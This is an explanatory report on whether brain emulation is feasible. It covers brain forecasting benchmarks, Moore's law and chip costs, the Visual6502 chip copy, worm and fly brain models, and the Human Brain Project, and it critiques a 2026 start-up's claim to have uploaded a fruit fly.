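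Whole-cell models have also improved much more in detail than in size. The 2012 model covered an organism with 525 genes, and the 2026 model covers a minimal cell with 493. Models of larger bacteria, such as *E. coli*, have not included all of their genes. A typical bacterium's genome is roughly ten times the size of the minimal cell's, while a human brain has more than 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

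### What matched brain data look like

AlphaFold learned from pairs of sequences and structures. A similar system for brains would need wiring and activity data from the same animals. The closest thing to a whole-brain example is the larval zebrafish that Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded and scanned.

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) turned that recording into a forecasting test. The researchers held a six-day-old fish's head still, left its tail free to move and showed it nine kinds of moving or flashing images over about two hours. A microscope recorded the glow of 71,721 neurons roughly once a second. A model is given either four or 256 of these time steps and has to predict the next 32, or about half a minute of activity. Its score is the average difference between its predictions and the recorded activity.

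The best models beat simple guesses, but not always by much. One such guess is each neuron's average response to the same image in earlier repeats, regardless of the fish's current activity. When models were given only four time steps and had to predict the last of the 32, 53 of 120 test runs beat this guess.

Surprisingly, four quite different models performed about equally well with the longer window, including one that predicts each neuron from its own past alone. Information about other neurons did not clearly help, even though a connectome is supposed to explain how neurons influence one another. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that the models make poor use of this information. The recording may also be partly responsible, because images taken a second apart miss most of the fast signalling between neurons.

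Researchers can't use the fish's wiring to settle the question until they finish its connectome. Modellers have used wiring to predict activity in parts of the fly's brain, but they had to take the wiring and activity data from different flies.

The size of brain researchers' data shortage depends on what they want a system to learn. One fish provides a single example of a whole brain, whereas AlphaFold was trained on roughly 100,000 proteins. But if the aim is to infer a neuron's activity from its shape and connections, the same fish could provide about 70,000 examples. These would be less informative than 70,000 proteins, because the neurons influence each other and were all recorded during the same two hours. They might also be of little use for predicting the activity of neurons in a mouse. Brain researchers also have no equivalent of the billions of related protein sequences that helped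 AlphaFold infer which amino acids touch.

Checking a brain model is harder too. A protein's measured structure is a fairly definite target, but brain activity is partly random, so even a perfect model would make some errors on ZAPBench. Lueckmann and colleagues say nobody knows how large those errors would be. ZAPBench is also less strict than CASP, because the recordings used for scoring are public.

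A high ZAPBench score would not by itself make a model an emulation, since the benchmark is open to models that ignore biology entirely. A more relevant result would be a model that learned how wiring relates to activity in some fish, then predicted another fish's activity from its wiring. That would require several datasets of matched wiring and activity, though Schons expects later ones to be much cheaper than the first. He calls inferring activity from structure speculative but "surprisingly underexplored", and thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could help determine how much data, and of what kind, a mammalian brain would need.

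## What do integrated circuits show?

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon carrying many transistors, the tiny switches from which engineers build computers. Advocates of brain emulation usually cite the decades of exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. This trend outlasted many predictions of its end, but an enormous market supported it, and parts of it have now stopped. Chips also offer a more direct test of emulation. Three enthusiasts photographed an old processor, traced its wiring and ran its original programs on the resulting model. They succeeded because they already knew how a transistor behaves, whereas brain modellers don't know neurons that well.

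### Moore's forecasts

Electronics magazine published Gordon Moore's *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965) when he was research director at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. Moore argued that adding components to a chip spread the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but also made a ruinous defect more likely. At any given time, some number of components per chip therefore gave the lowest cost per component. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

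According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Gordon Moore drew his trend line through only five points. But he also checked whether the result was physically plausible. Existing manufacturing tolerances allowed 250,000 components per square inch, so the 65,000 he predicted for a single chip would fit into about a quarter of a square inch. He thought that making such chips reliably would take engineering effort but no fundamental research. Advocates of brain emulation can make a similar check for mapping a mouse brain, since the main steps already work on small samples, but not yet for finding the parameters of its neurons.

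The forecast was quite accurate. In 1975 Moore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by 1980. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) explains his reasoning. Some of the earlier growth had come from designers wasting less of each chip's area, and Moore expected a new type of memory chip to use up the remaining savings. The new chips failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, so growth slowed to the rate he had predicted almost immediately, earlier than he expected.

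Mollick argues that Moore's law looks so accurate partly because people kept redefining it. It first described the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component, then the complexity of the most complex chips on sale, then the density of memory chips and later also the speed of processors. Moore's 1975 graph had no points for 1965 to 1968 because he could find no chips from those years that came close to the complexity that was possible.

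Mollick found that the density of memory chips sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s doubled about every 26 months. Popular articles usually give 18 months, but nobody he asked could trace that figure to its source. Over ten years, doubling every 12 months gives a thousandfold increase, while doubling every 26 months gives only about a 25-fold increase. Anyone who says that brain mapping will follow Moore's law therefore has to specify the doubling time they mean.

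### Predictions of the end

Chipmakers print circuit patterns with light, a process called photolithography. Mollick reports that the industry expected this process to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and some firms developed expensive alternatives. But engineers improved photolithography, and manufacturers still use it.

Moore said he could never see more than a couple of generations ahead, but "those walls keep receding", as Physics World quotes him. Intel's Mark Bohr joked that the end was always ten years away, according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. His colleague Mayberry explained in Scientific American's *Moore's Law* that any one technology would eventually reach its limits, but Intel had been modifying its technology every five or seven years for four decades. The industry could therefore keep advancing even when sceptics were right about the limits of a particular process.

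Later predictions of when Moore's law would end were more accurate. In 2007 Moore predicted that it would end in 10 to 15 years, according to a Slashdot post by javipas, *End of Moore's Law in 10-15 years?*, which added that he had wrongly predicted its end before. His new range ended in 2022. In September of that year, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered the law dead, while Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, disagreed, according to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*.

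Optimists made bad forecasts too. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* lists predictions of 10-terahertz chips alongside predictions that Moore's law would end. Ordinary processors still run at a few gigahertz, more than a thousand times slower.

### What has slowed or stopped

Heat ended the rapid rise in clock speeds. In 1965 Moore had asked whether tens of thousands of components would overheat a chip, and answered that smaller circuits could run faster while using the same power per unit of area. Engineers now call this relationship Dennard scaling. It ended in the mid-2000s, as an archived version of the Wikipedia article notes. Very small transistors leak current, and designers could no longer keep lowering the voltage to compensate.

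Manufacturers could still add transistors, so they put several processors on each chip instead of making one processor much faster. Large simulations therefore have to run on many processors at once, which is why communication delays between processors slowed Fudan University's model.

Density has continued to rise, but more slowly. EPFL's *X-ray world record*, from 2024, says that advanced chips can have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre. The tolerances Moore described in 1965 would have allowed about 390. That increase amounts to 18 doublings in 59 years, or one every 3.3 years. The number of transistors per chip grew faster than this because chips also became larger and designers made better use of the area on each chip.

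Cost per transistor matters more for forecasts of emulation, and it may have stopped falling. Chipmakers make chips on silicon wafers and name each generation after a nominal length, such as 3 or 2 nanometres. Public estimates of wafer prices come mostly from press reports and consultancies, and they differ. Design & Reuse gives $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer from TSMC, the leading manufacturer, and at least $30,000 for a 2-nanometre one. PhoneArena's *Great news for phone buyers* reports only $22,000 to $24,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer. Live in the Future (2026) estimates that transistor density rises by 15% to 23% between the two generations.

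| Reported price of a 2-nanometre wafer | Increase over 3 nanometres | Implied change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 50% | 22% to 30% higher |
| $22,000 to $24,000 | 10% to 20% | between 11% lower and 4% higher |

The calculation ignores any difference in the share of chips that work. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* uses its own cost model to estimate that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 in TSMC's 5-nanometre generation and about $11 in its 1.6-nanometre one. The exact figures are doubtful, but even the most favourable prices in the table imply a much smaller fall than the halvings of earlier decades. Better chip designs can still make computing cheaper for a while, but the 2008 roadmap's date of 2111 for affordable molecular simulation requires steady improvement for another 85 years.

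### Customers and roadmaps

Mollick attributes much of the trend's regularity to competition in the market for memory chips. Demand was almost unlimited, and because rival chips were interchangeable, customers chose mainly by price. The first company to sell a new generation could expand production and cut its costs before competitors released theirs.

Between 1976 and 1979 the Japanese government spent about $250 million on joint research by five electronics companies, which was 40% of the programme's cost. For the next generation of memory, called 64K, Japanese companies improved their existing designs. Most American companies tried more ambitious techniques, ran into problems and reached the market almost two years later. By 1983 Japan had three-quarters of the world market. Mollick argues that without this competition the American delays would have postponed the whole generation. Companies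 now lost sales if they fell behind the usual pace or attempted too much at once.

The industry also coordinated its plans. From the 1990s, American and later international roadmaps set out the machines and materials that each new generation of chips would need, so that suppliers could develop them in time. Mollick includes the national roadmaps among the factors that reinforced the trend but doesn't estimate their contribution. The roadmaps can't explain the trend's early years, and Moore recalled that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around his 1975 forecast.

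Brain mapping has roadmaps, including Payne's plan for E11 Bio and Wellcome's proposal for a mouse connectome. These set targets and estimate costs, but there are no competing suppliers who would lose customers by missing the targets. The main buyers are governments and charities, and they might be satisfied with a few connectomes of each species. Neuroscientists do benefit from products developed for other markets, particularly graphics processors and AI software. That makes continued progress more likely in automated tracing and simulation than in recording living brains, which has fewer customers outside neuroscience and medicine.

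*Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (Kording, 2011) makes a more hopeful comparison between chips and the tools of neuroscience. Kording thought molecular biology might advance even faster than computer speeds, until the main difficulty was interpreting data rather than obtaining it. He later tested how hard interpretation might be on a chip for which he could get all the data he wanted.

### Copying the 6502

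The chip was the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor. It and a nearly identical version ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's video game console. Engineers had laid it out by hand, and *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* says the original paper designs are long gone. Archaeology magazine reports that people no longer understood how the chip worked.

In 2009 Greg James and the brothers Barry and Brian Silverman set out to recover this knowledge in a project called Visual6502. *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010) describes their method.

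1. They exposed the silicon and photographed its surface through a microscope.
2. They stripped off the upper layers, photographed the silicon underneath and aligned the two images.
3. They traced the outlines of about 20,000 components as polygons, one physical layer at a time.
4. Software found where the polygons touched or crossed. Simple rules turned these contacts into a netlist, which is a list of the transistors and the wires joining them.
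5. A simulator treated each transistor as a switch and calculated which wires were at high or low voltage.

They made only eight errors while tracing and corrected each one as they went. James did the tracing in about a month of his spare time. The model worked as soon as the tracing was complete and could run original programs, including Atari games.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports that the team identified 3,510 transistors in the photographs but couldn't capture one layer, and had to infer another 1,018 transistors from the pattern of the circuit. The team could do this because the missing transistors have a standard role, which is to keep a wire at high voltage until another transistor pulls it low. Neuroscientists have no standard circuit design from which to infer the receptors and ion channels that electron micrographs miss.

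The Visual6502 model is an emulation, not just a simulation, and it supports the 2008 roadmap's assumption that copying a system doesn't require a theory of the whole. The simulator was simple and could have run other chips of the same type. Almost everything specific to the 6502 came from the chip's wiring.

### Studying the copy as if it were a brain

Jonas and Kording used the model to test neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand. They treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's behaviours. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, covering every transistor and wire.

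Neuroscientists often damage part of a brain and observe which abilities disappear. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checking whether each game still drew its first image. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,560 proved necessary for all three games, 200 for two and 186 for only one. The other 1,565 made no difference. (The published counts add up to one too many.)

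Some of the 186 transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need while starting up. A careless researcher might mistake them for "Donkey Kong transistors".

Other common methods produced results that looked very much like results from real brains.

| Method | Result | How the chip actually works |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | There is only one physical type |
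| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few transistors respond strongly to particular brightness levels | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Averaging activity across a region | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | Some real influences, but none from the accumulator to the registers in Pitfall | The accumulator does affect the registers |
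| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the clock and the memory read-write signal | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

None of the methods recovered the explanation an engineering student would give, which describes the chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out using registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

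The test was hard in some ways. Jonas and Kording say they used the methods naively. They simulated only the start of each game, with nobody playing, and did not run programs designed to isolate a single operation. They also expect better theories to help, since someone who knew about adders could look for one. In other ways the test was easier than studying a brain, because the chip is deterministic, has far fewer parts than most brains, and they could measure everything in it. Their results are good evidence that more data will not automatically produce understanding, but weaker evidence that neuroscientists, who can design new experiments, will fail to understand brains.

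The damaged transistors also show how little a simple behavioural test can prove about an emulation. About 45% of the faults stopped none of the games from starting, so a copy with one of those faults would have passed a test that checked only whether games start. Longer play would probably expose some of these faults, but a brain modeller would be wise to compare the model's internal activity with recordings as well. If the model behaved wrongly, the methods in the table might not help much in finding the mistake.

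### Scanning modern chips

The 6502's components were large enough to photograph through a light microscope. Modern transistors have features only a few nanometres across. Electron microscopes can resolve them, but technicians have to remove the chip layer by layer, as in block-face imaging of brains.

X-rays can pass through an intact sample, but no available lens focuses them finely enough. A method called ptychography works without one. Researchers move the sample through an X-ray beam in small overlapping steps, record how the rays scatter at each position and use an algorithm to reconstruct the image. According to *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022), the first test used part of a 22-nanometre Intel processor.

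Progress since then has been uneven. EPFL reports that a team at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute reached a resolution of 15 nanometres in 2017, then improved it by only one or two nanometres over several years. The researchers then discovered that the beam was wobbling, so they took many short exposures, corrected for the movement and reached 4 nanometres in 2024. An image at 4 nanometres has about 50 times as many points in the same volume as one at 15.

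The sample was less than 5 micrometres wide, and the team had to cut it out of the chip. Collecting the data took 40 hours, though Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) says that a better X-ray source could in theory reduce this to one hour. It adds that the researchers are also exploring the use of the technique on brain tissue.

The method is still far too slow for whole brains. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues report a speed of 14,000 points per second in *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024). At that speed, imaging one cubic millimetre of brain at 20 nanometres, which is fine enough to trace neurons, would take about 280 years. The hoped-for 40-fold improvement would reduce this to seven years. Wellcome's plan for imaging a mouse brain with electron microscopes allows about a fifth of a microscope-year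 per cubic millimetre. Even this comparison is too favourable to X-rays, because brain tissue gives less contrast than silicon and metal, and radiation damages it more easily.

Chips remain difficult to scan. An early system described in Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* imaged a 5-micrometre square in under a minute, and the article suggested that an area 10,000 times larger would soon take no longer. But in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues still consider such methods too slow for large-scale inspection. They plan to save time by exploiting the regular layout of chips, a shortcut that isn't available for brain tissue.

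Unlike connectomics, chip scanning has commercial customers. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) says that chip factories looking for faults need results within about a day. It describes a laboratory instrument that resolves 160-nanometre features and replaces a detector that needed about 240 hours to scan the same region. That resolution is much too coarse to trace the thinnest nerve fibres, but brain mappers may benefit if the chip industry keeps paying for improvements.

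### How brains differ from chips

Engineers designed the 6502 to have scale separation, meaning that its overall behaviour would not depend on fine physical details. Each logic gate pushes its output back towards a high or low voltage, so small disturbances fade instead of building up. Brains, by contrast, evolved without any pressure to work in a way that people could simplify.

A single rule also describes every transistor the Visual6502 team traced. According to Jonas and Kording, the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron and a similar diversity of proteins at each synapse. If each transistor had needed even 100 adjustable parameters, Schons's minimum for a simple model neuron, the team would have had to find more than 350,000 values that its photographs did not show.

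The 6502's wiring stays fixed while it runs. Its programs come from an outside source, such as a game cartridge, and the chip can start from a reset, so the team never had to capture the state of a working machine. In a brain, much of what an animal has learned depends on the strength and arrangement of its synapses, which change throughout its life. A scan has to record those memories along with the machinery, and the model needs rules for how the synapses will keep changing.

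Brains may be easier to copy than chips in one way, because a brain model might tolerate many more small tracing errors than a chip model can. Forcing a single transistor on stopped all three games in 44% of cases, while brains routinely survive the loss of individual neurons.

Jonas and Kording consider the 6502 closer in scale to the worm *C. elegans* than to a mouse. The worm has less than a tenth as many neurons as the chip has traced transistors. Yet a small team produced a working 6502 in about a year, while there is still no great model of the worm 40 years after its connectome. The number of parts can't explain that difference, but the lack of a known rule for each of the worm's parts probably explains much of it.

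## Why did earlier brain simulation projects fall short?

Early brain simulation projects fell short mainly because researchers built models before anyone had measured what the models needed. The worm *C. elegans* has had a published wiring map since 1986, but the map leaves out much of what determines how its neurons behave. Europe's Human Brain Project had far more money, but it aimed to simulate a human brain by 2023 without a connectome of any mammal. A 2024 model of the fruit fly's brain did much better on a narrower task, which partly supports advocates' argument that earlier projects lacked data and tools. None of these cases shows that brain emulation is impossible in principle, though it is getting harder for optimists to explain why worm simulations still fall short.

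### Forty years of worm models

A 2025 essay in Asterisk traces the attempts to turn the worm's wiring into a working model. In 1991 two researchers published a biophysical model of how the worm moves. Teams in Oregon and Japan announced more ambitious plans in the late 1990s, but neither team carried them out. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that responded to pokes on its head and did little else. The group didn't know the electrical properties of the worm's neurons, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. Many other sets of values might have produced the same response for different reasons, so the virtual worm was a simulation rather than an emulation.

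The best-known attempt, OpenWorm, grew out of a tweet on 1 January 2010, in which the engineer Giovanni Idili resolved to simulate the worm's whole brain. By early 2011, he and Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student, had assembled a team. The project was open-source and run by a scattered group of academics. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* explains that OpenWorm combined the connectome with models of ion channels and of the worm's body. A newer Chinese model, BAAIWorm, runs the brain and body in a loop so that each affects the other as the worm moves. Schons admires what both teams did with little funding, but describes the simulated worms' behaviour as "limited and often inaccurate".

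David Dalrymple, a researcher at MIT, thought OpenWorm fell short because it relied largely on data from dead worms. His project, Nemaload, was meant to use optogenetics, a technique for controlling neurons with light, to disturb living worms' brains many thousands of times and record the results. In 2011 he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating a worm's brain were still an open problem in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012.

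OpenWorm still exists, but an essay in Asterisk reports that it has made no substantial progress in ten years towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain, and attributes this to a lack of data. The essay's writer, who is also building a worm simulation, has a stake in the view that the obstacle is temporary.

### What the wiring map leaves out

The 1986 map was less complete than people often assume. It was pieced together from five worms, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) found that it still had a major gap in the ventral nerve cord. Earlier researchers had filled the gap by assuming, without good reason, that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of the others. The paper also cautioned that knowing the wiring was probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but might not be sufficient.

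Even a perfect map would not show how strong each connection is, and it would not always show whether the connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. For example, one of the worm's temperature-sensing neurons has the molecular machinery to inhibit its neighbour but excites it instead by releasing a different chemical.

The map doesn't show how each neuron turns its inputs into activity either. Modellers of other animals usually start with a standard model of a neuron that fires spikes. *Investigating dynamical properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome through full-network simulations* (Kunert, Shlizerman and Kutz, 2013) reports that researchers have consistently failed to find classical sodium-based spikes in worm neurons, so the standard models don't fit. For decades the only way to measure a neuron's electrical properties was to attach an electrode to it by hand, and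 a skilled experimenter could measure about three neurons at a time.

Optical recording now covers far more neurons, but at best only about half of the worm's, and fewer when it crawls. Researchers must also work out which glowing dot is which neuron. One solution is to breed worms whose neurons carry identifying colours, but some neurons are dim and others sit in a crowded cluster where they are easy to confuse. The added genes also make the worms sluggish. One strain crawls at 0.03 millimetres per second or less, while ordinary worms average 0.15. Even a complete recording of such a worm might not show how a healthy one behaves.

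### Measured signals against the map

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), from Princeton University, is the most direct test of how well the worm's wiring predicts its activity. The researchers immobilised 113 worms but kept them awake. Every 30 seconds they activated a single neuron with a focused laser while a microscope recorded the other neurons. No single worm gave a full set of measurements, but together the recordings covered 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs.

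A pair of neurons counted as functionally connected if activating one reliably changed the activity of the other. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed this strict test. Many pairs with a direct synapse showed no functional connection.

Signals can reach a neuron by several routes, so Randi and colleagues built a model of the whole network rather than comparing each pair's response with its synapse count. They took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign from gene activity, and made common assumptions about timing. When they activated neurons in the model, pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the sizes of the responses matched very poorly. The model scored below 0 on the usual scale, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing the average response for every pair.

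Next they used a computer to find the connection strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding connections missing from the map. The match improved but was still poor, so bad guesses about strength and sign were probably not the only problem.

Some of the missing signals travel outside the synapses. Neurons can release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any neuron with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that had trouble releasing neuropeptides. Activity in the mutants matched the wiring somewhat better than activity in normal worms did. In 53 pairs of neurons, signals passed between the two in normal worms but not in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely without synapses. Some of these signals took effect in less than a second, although biologists had mostly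 thought of neuropeptides as slow background influences.

The experiment has limits. The model's assumptions about timing and neuron behaviour may be wrong, which would explain some of the mismatch. The worms came from a sluggish strain, and the laser activated only one neuron at a time. Drifting chemicals may also matter less in a mouse than in a worm, because a mouse's brain is so much larger that the chemicals could arrive too slowly or weakly to have the same effect.

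One result supports optimism. When Randi and colleagues built a model from the measured responses instead of the wiring, it predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than either the synapse counts or the anatomical model. Information missing from the wiring can therefore be measured, at least in a worm's head. But the measurements came from living neurons, whereas the 2008 roadmap was written in the hope that scanning dead tissue would provide most of the necessary data. Activating each neuron once, at one every 30 seconds, would take 49 days in a fly's brain and 67 years in a mouse's.

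Worm modellers have since used the atlas in fairly modest ways. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of a core set of neurons that control forward and backward movement. Its builders activated these neurons one at a time and compared the results with the Princeton data. Modelling the whole animal is a much larger job, and *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

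### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at EPFL in Switzerland, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. By 2009 he had built elements of a rat brain and claimed that a detailed, functional human brain could follow within ten years, according to BBC News' *Artificial brain '10 years away'*. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* quotes him as saying, "We can do it in 10 years."

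Researchers disagreed about what counted as simulating a brain. When Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced in November 2009 that his team had simulated a cat's brain, Markram wrote to IBM accusing him of "mass deception". Modha's work won a major supercomputing prize. The field still has no standard way of judging such claims, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so a project could declare success or failure largely by its own criteria.

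In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project for one of two research grants, each worth about a billion euros. The project aimed to simulate the entire human brain on a supercomputer by 2023, according to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* reported that the award angered many neuroscientists, partly because research money was short.

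In July 2014 more than 250 European neuroscientists threatened to boycott the project. One critic, Peter Dayan of University College London, called the aim of a larger-scale simulation "radically premature" (Mind Matters, 2020). A review panel appointed by the Commission echoed some of the criticism in 2015, and The Scientist summarised the panel's verdict as reform or die.

Dayan's word "premature" refers to the order of the work. He could have believed that brains can be simulated and still have objected to starting with a human one. The absence of a simulated human brain in 2023 supports that objection, but it is little evidence that the task is impossible.

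The project then changed course. *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* says it effectively became a software project that organised existing brain data, built tools to search them and developed simulators for other researchers. Katrin Amunts, its scientific director, replied that a research infrastructure had been part of the proposal from the start. Even if she is right, the project had become famous for a different goal.

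The Human Brain Project had spent about €600 million when it ended in September 2023, well short of its €1 billion budget at launch, according to Research Professional News' *The successes and setbacks of the Human Brain Project*. The project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* lists more than 3,000 publications, including 2,252 journal articles, by researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries. The project's most lasting product is EBRAINS, a shared research infrastructure. The European Commission also credits the project with medical advances, such as a technology developed in Amsterdam to restore some sight to blind people.

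A panel of experts that assessed the project's full ten years reached a "strongly positive conclusion", according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*. EBRAINS is not a neutral source, but there is no reason to doubt that the project produced useful neuroscience. It did not, however, produce a simulated human brain. One of Blue Brain's larger models had 4.2 million neurons, which is about 2% of the neurons in a rat's brain if, as Schons estimates, a rat has three times as many neurons as a mouse.

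The missing €400 million probably doesn't explain the shortfall. Wellcome estimated in 2023 that mapping a single mouse brain would cost at least $7 billion, so even the full budget could not have paid for a map of a mouse brain, let alone a human one. Rodent modellers had to infer most connections from statistics. The genome project's planners also set an ambitious date, but they had a method that already worked on short stretches of DNA and a schedule for making it cheaper. Markram had no comparable method for measuring a whole mammalian brain. More computing power wouldn't have helped much either, as Fudan University's human-sized model later showed.

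### Testing the "missing data" reply on the fly

Advocates of emulation reply that the early projects came too soon. Asterisk points out that the calcium sensors that made whole-brain recording practical appeared only between 2013 and 2015, after OpenWorm had started and Nemaload had stopped. Schons makes a similar case about Blue Brain, though he exaggerates when he writes that there wasn't a single computational model of a worm in 2005, since the Hiroshima worm model was already a year old.

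If the reply is right, a model built with better data should work better. Researchers can test this on the fruit fly, because they finished its connectome in 2024 and had already studied its behaviour for decades. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 127,400 of the fly's neurons.

All the neurons follow the same simple rules. Each has a voltage v, which drifts back to its resting level when nothing happens, and a quantity g that represents the input it has recently received:

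T · dv/dt = g − (v − v_rest)

τ · dg/dt = −g

Here T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds, so an input fades faster than its effect on the voltage. When a neuron fires, g in each neuron it connects to rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse after a short delay, or falls by that amount if the firing neuron is inhibitory. A neuron fires and resets when its voltage climbs 7 millivolts above rest. By these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to signal at once to make a resting neuron fire, although fewer could do it by signalling repeatedly.

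The connectome supplied the number of synapses, and software predicted from the microscope images which neurons are inhibitory. Other values came from earlier work on flies. The 0.275 millivolts was the only number the team could adjust.

The team mostly studied feeding. They activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats through. The motor neuron responded every time. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it responded in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

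They then compared the model's predictions with real flies, partly by using light to switch neurons on or off.

| What the model had to predict | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Whether ten cell types known to respond to sugar would do so | 10 of 10 |
| Whether activating each of those types would extend the proboscis | 8 of 10 |
| Whether activating each of 106 cell types would extend the proboscis | 101 of 106 |
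| Which neurons flies need in order to respond to water | 5 of 6 |
| Which water-responsive neurons they can do without | 4 of 5 |

Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% agreed with experiments. That figure slightly overstates how well the model did, because one experiment covered 106 cell types, and only 14 of them made flies extend the proboscis. Someone who guessed "no effect" every time would have been right in 87% of those cases. The model identified ten of the 14. Its accuracy on the predictions outside that experiment was 84%.

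Some of the correct predictions were surprising. One group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae has 78 direct synapses onto a neuron that triggers grooming. But the model predicted that activating the group would have little effect on that neuron, and recordings from flies confirmed it. Nobody could have predicted this from the synapse count alone, because another group with 103 synapses activates the same neuron strongly.

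The model failed to predict that activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom extends the proboscis, probably because every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it. Inhibiting a neuron that has no other input therefore does nothing. In a real brain, many neurons are already active, and inhibiting one can free others to fire. Another cell type that the model got wrong, Usnea, appears to depend on neuropeptides, which the model omits. Shiu and colleagues cite the Princeton worm experiment as evidence of the same weakness.

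The fly model's success doesn't mean a fly is easier to emulate than a worm. Shiu and colleagues mainly asked yes-or-no questions about short, well-studied pathways from the senses to the muscles, whereas Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of responses across thousands of pairs of neurons. Standard models of spiking neurons also describe fly neurons better than worm neurons. The fly tests also involved very little of the brain. Even when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 200 times a second, only 455 neurons in the model responded, about 0.4% of the total.

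The model leaves out hunger, learning and changing moods, and it does not simulate flight, courtship or song. It also leaves out the shapes of neurons and the direct electrical links between them. It is still good evidence that a model with accurate wiring can predict simple reflexes with almost no adjustment. This supports the reply about missing data for simple reflexes, but we still don't know how much more data it would take to model the rest of what a fly does.

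### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom and then eats, beside an image of flickering neurons. The company's co-founder presented the fly as the first whole-brain emulation in a body to produce several behaviours, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* repeated the claim. A few days later the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

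Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. The team included Philip Shiu, whose 2024 model serves as the fly's brain. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing physical simulation of a fly. The brain and body models exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When virtual dust settles on the antennae, for instance, the software activates touch neurons in the brain model. Activity spreads to neurons that would normally send a grooming command to the body, and the software passes the command on.

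A few neurons in the brain model set the simulated fly's speed and direction, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from brain to body. Eon uses a handful of them, and the team manually chose how strongly each one affects the body. Eon also concedes that the visual activity in the video has little influence on what the fly does.

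In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could therefore replace the brain model. The video would look much the same if the script told the body to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* suggests that this kind of body could make even random signals look like fly behaviour. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, one of Eon's advisers, said he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

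Andregg answered that uploading comes in degrees. Preserving Hope replied that by this standard the 2024 model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body.

The critics are right about the video, but their criticism doesn't undermine the 2024 results, which Shiu and colleagues checked against living flies. Eon could apply the same kind of check to its virtual fly by shuffling the connections and seeing whether the behaviour breaks down, but its account doesn't describe such a test. The company says it would like to add the nerve cord, and the connectome that the Harvard and Princeton laboratories published in June 2026 includes one.

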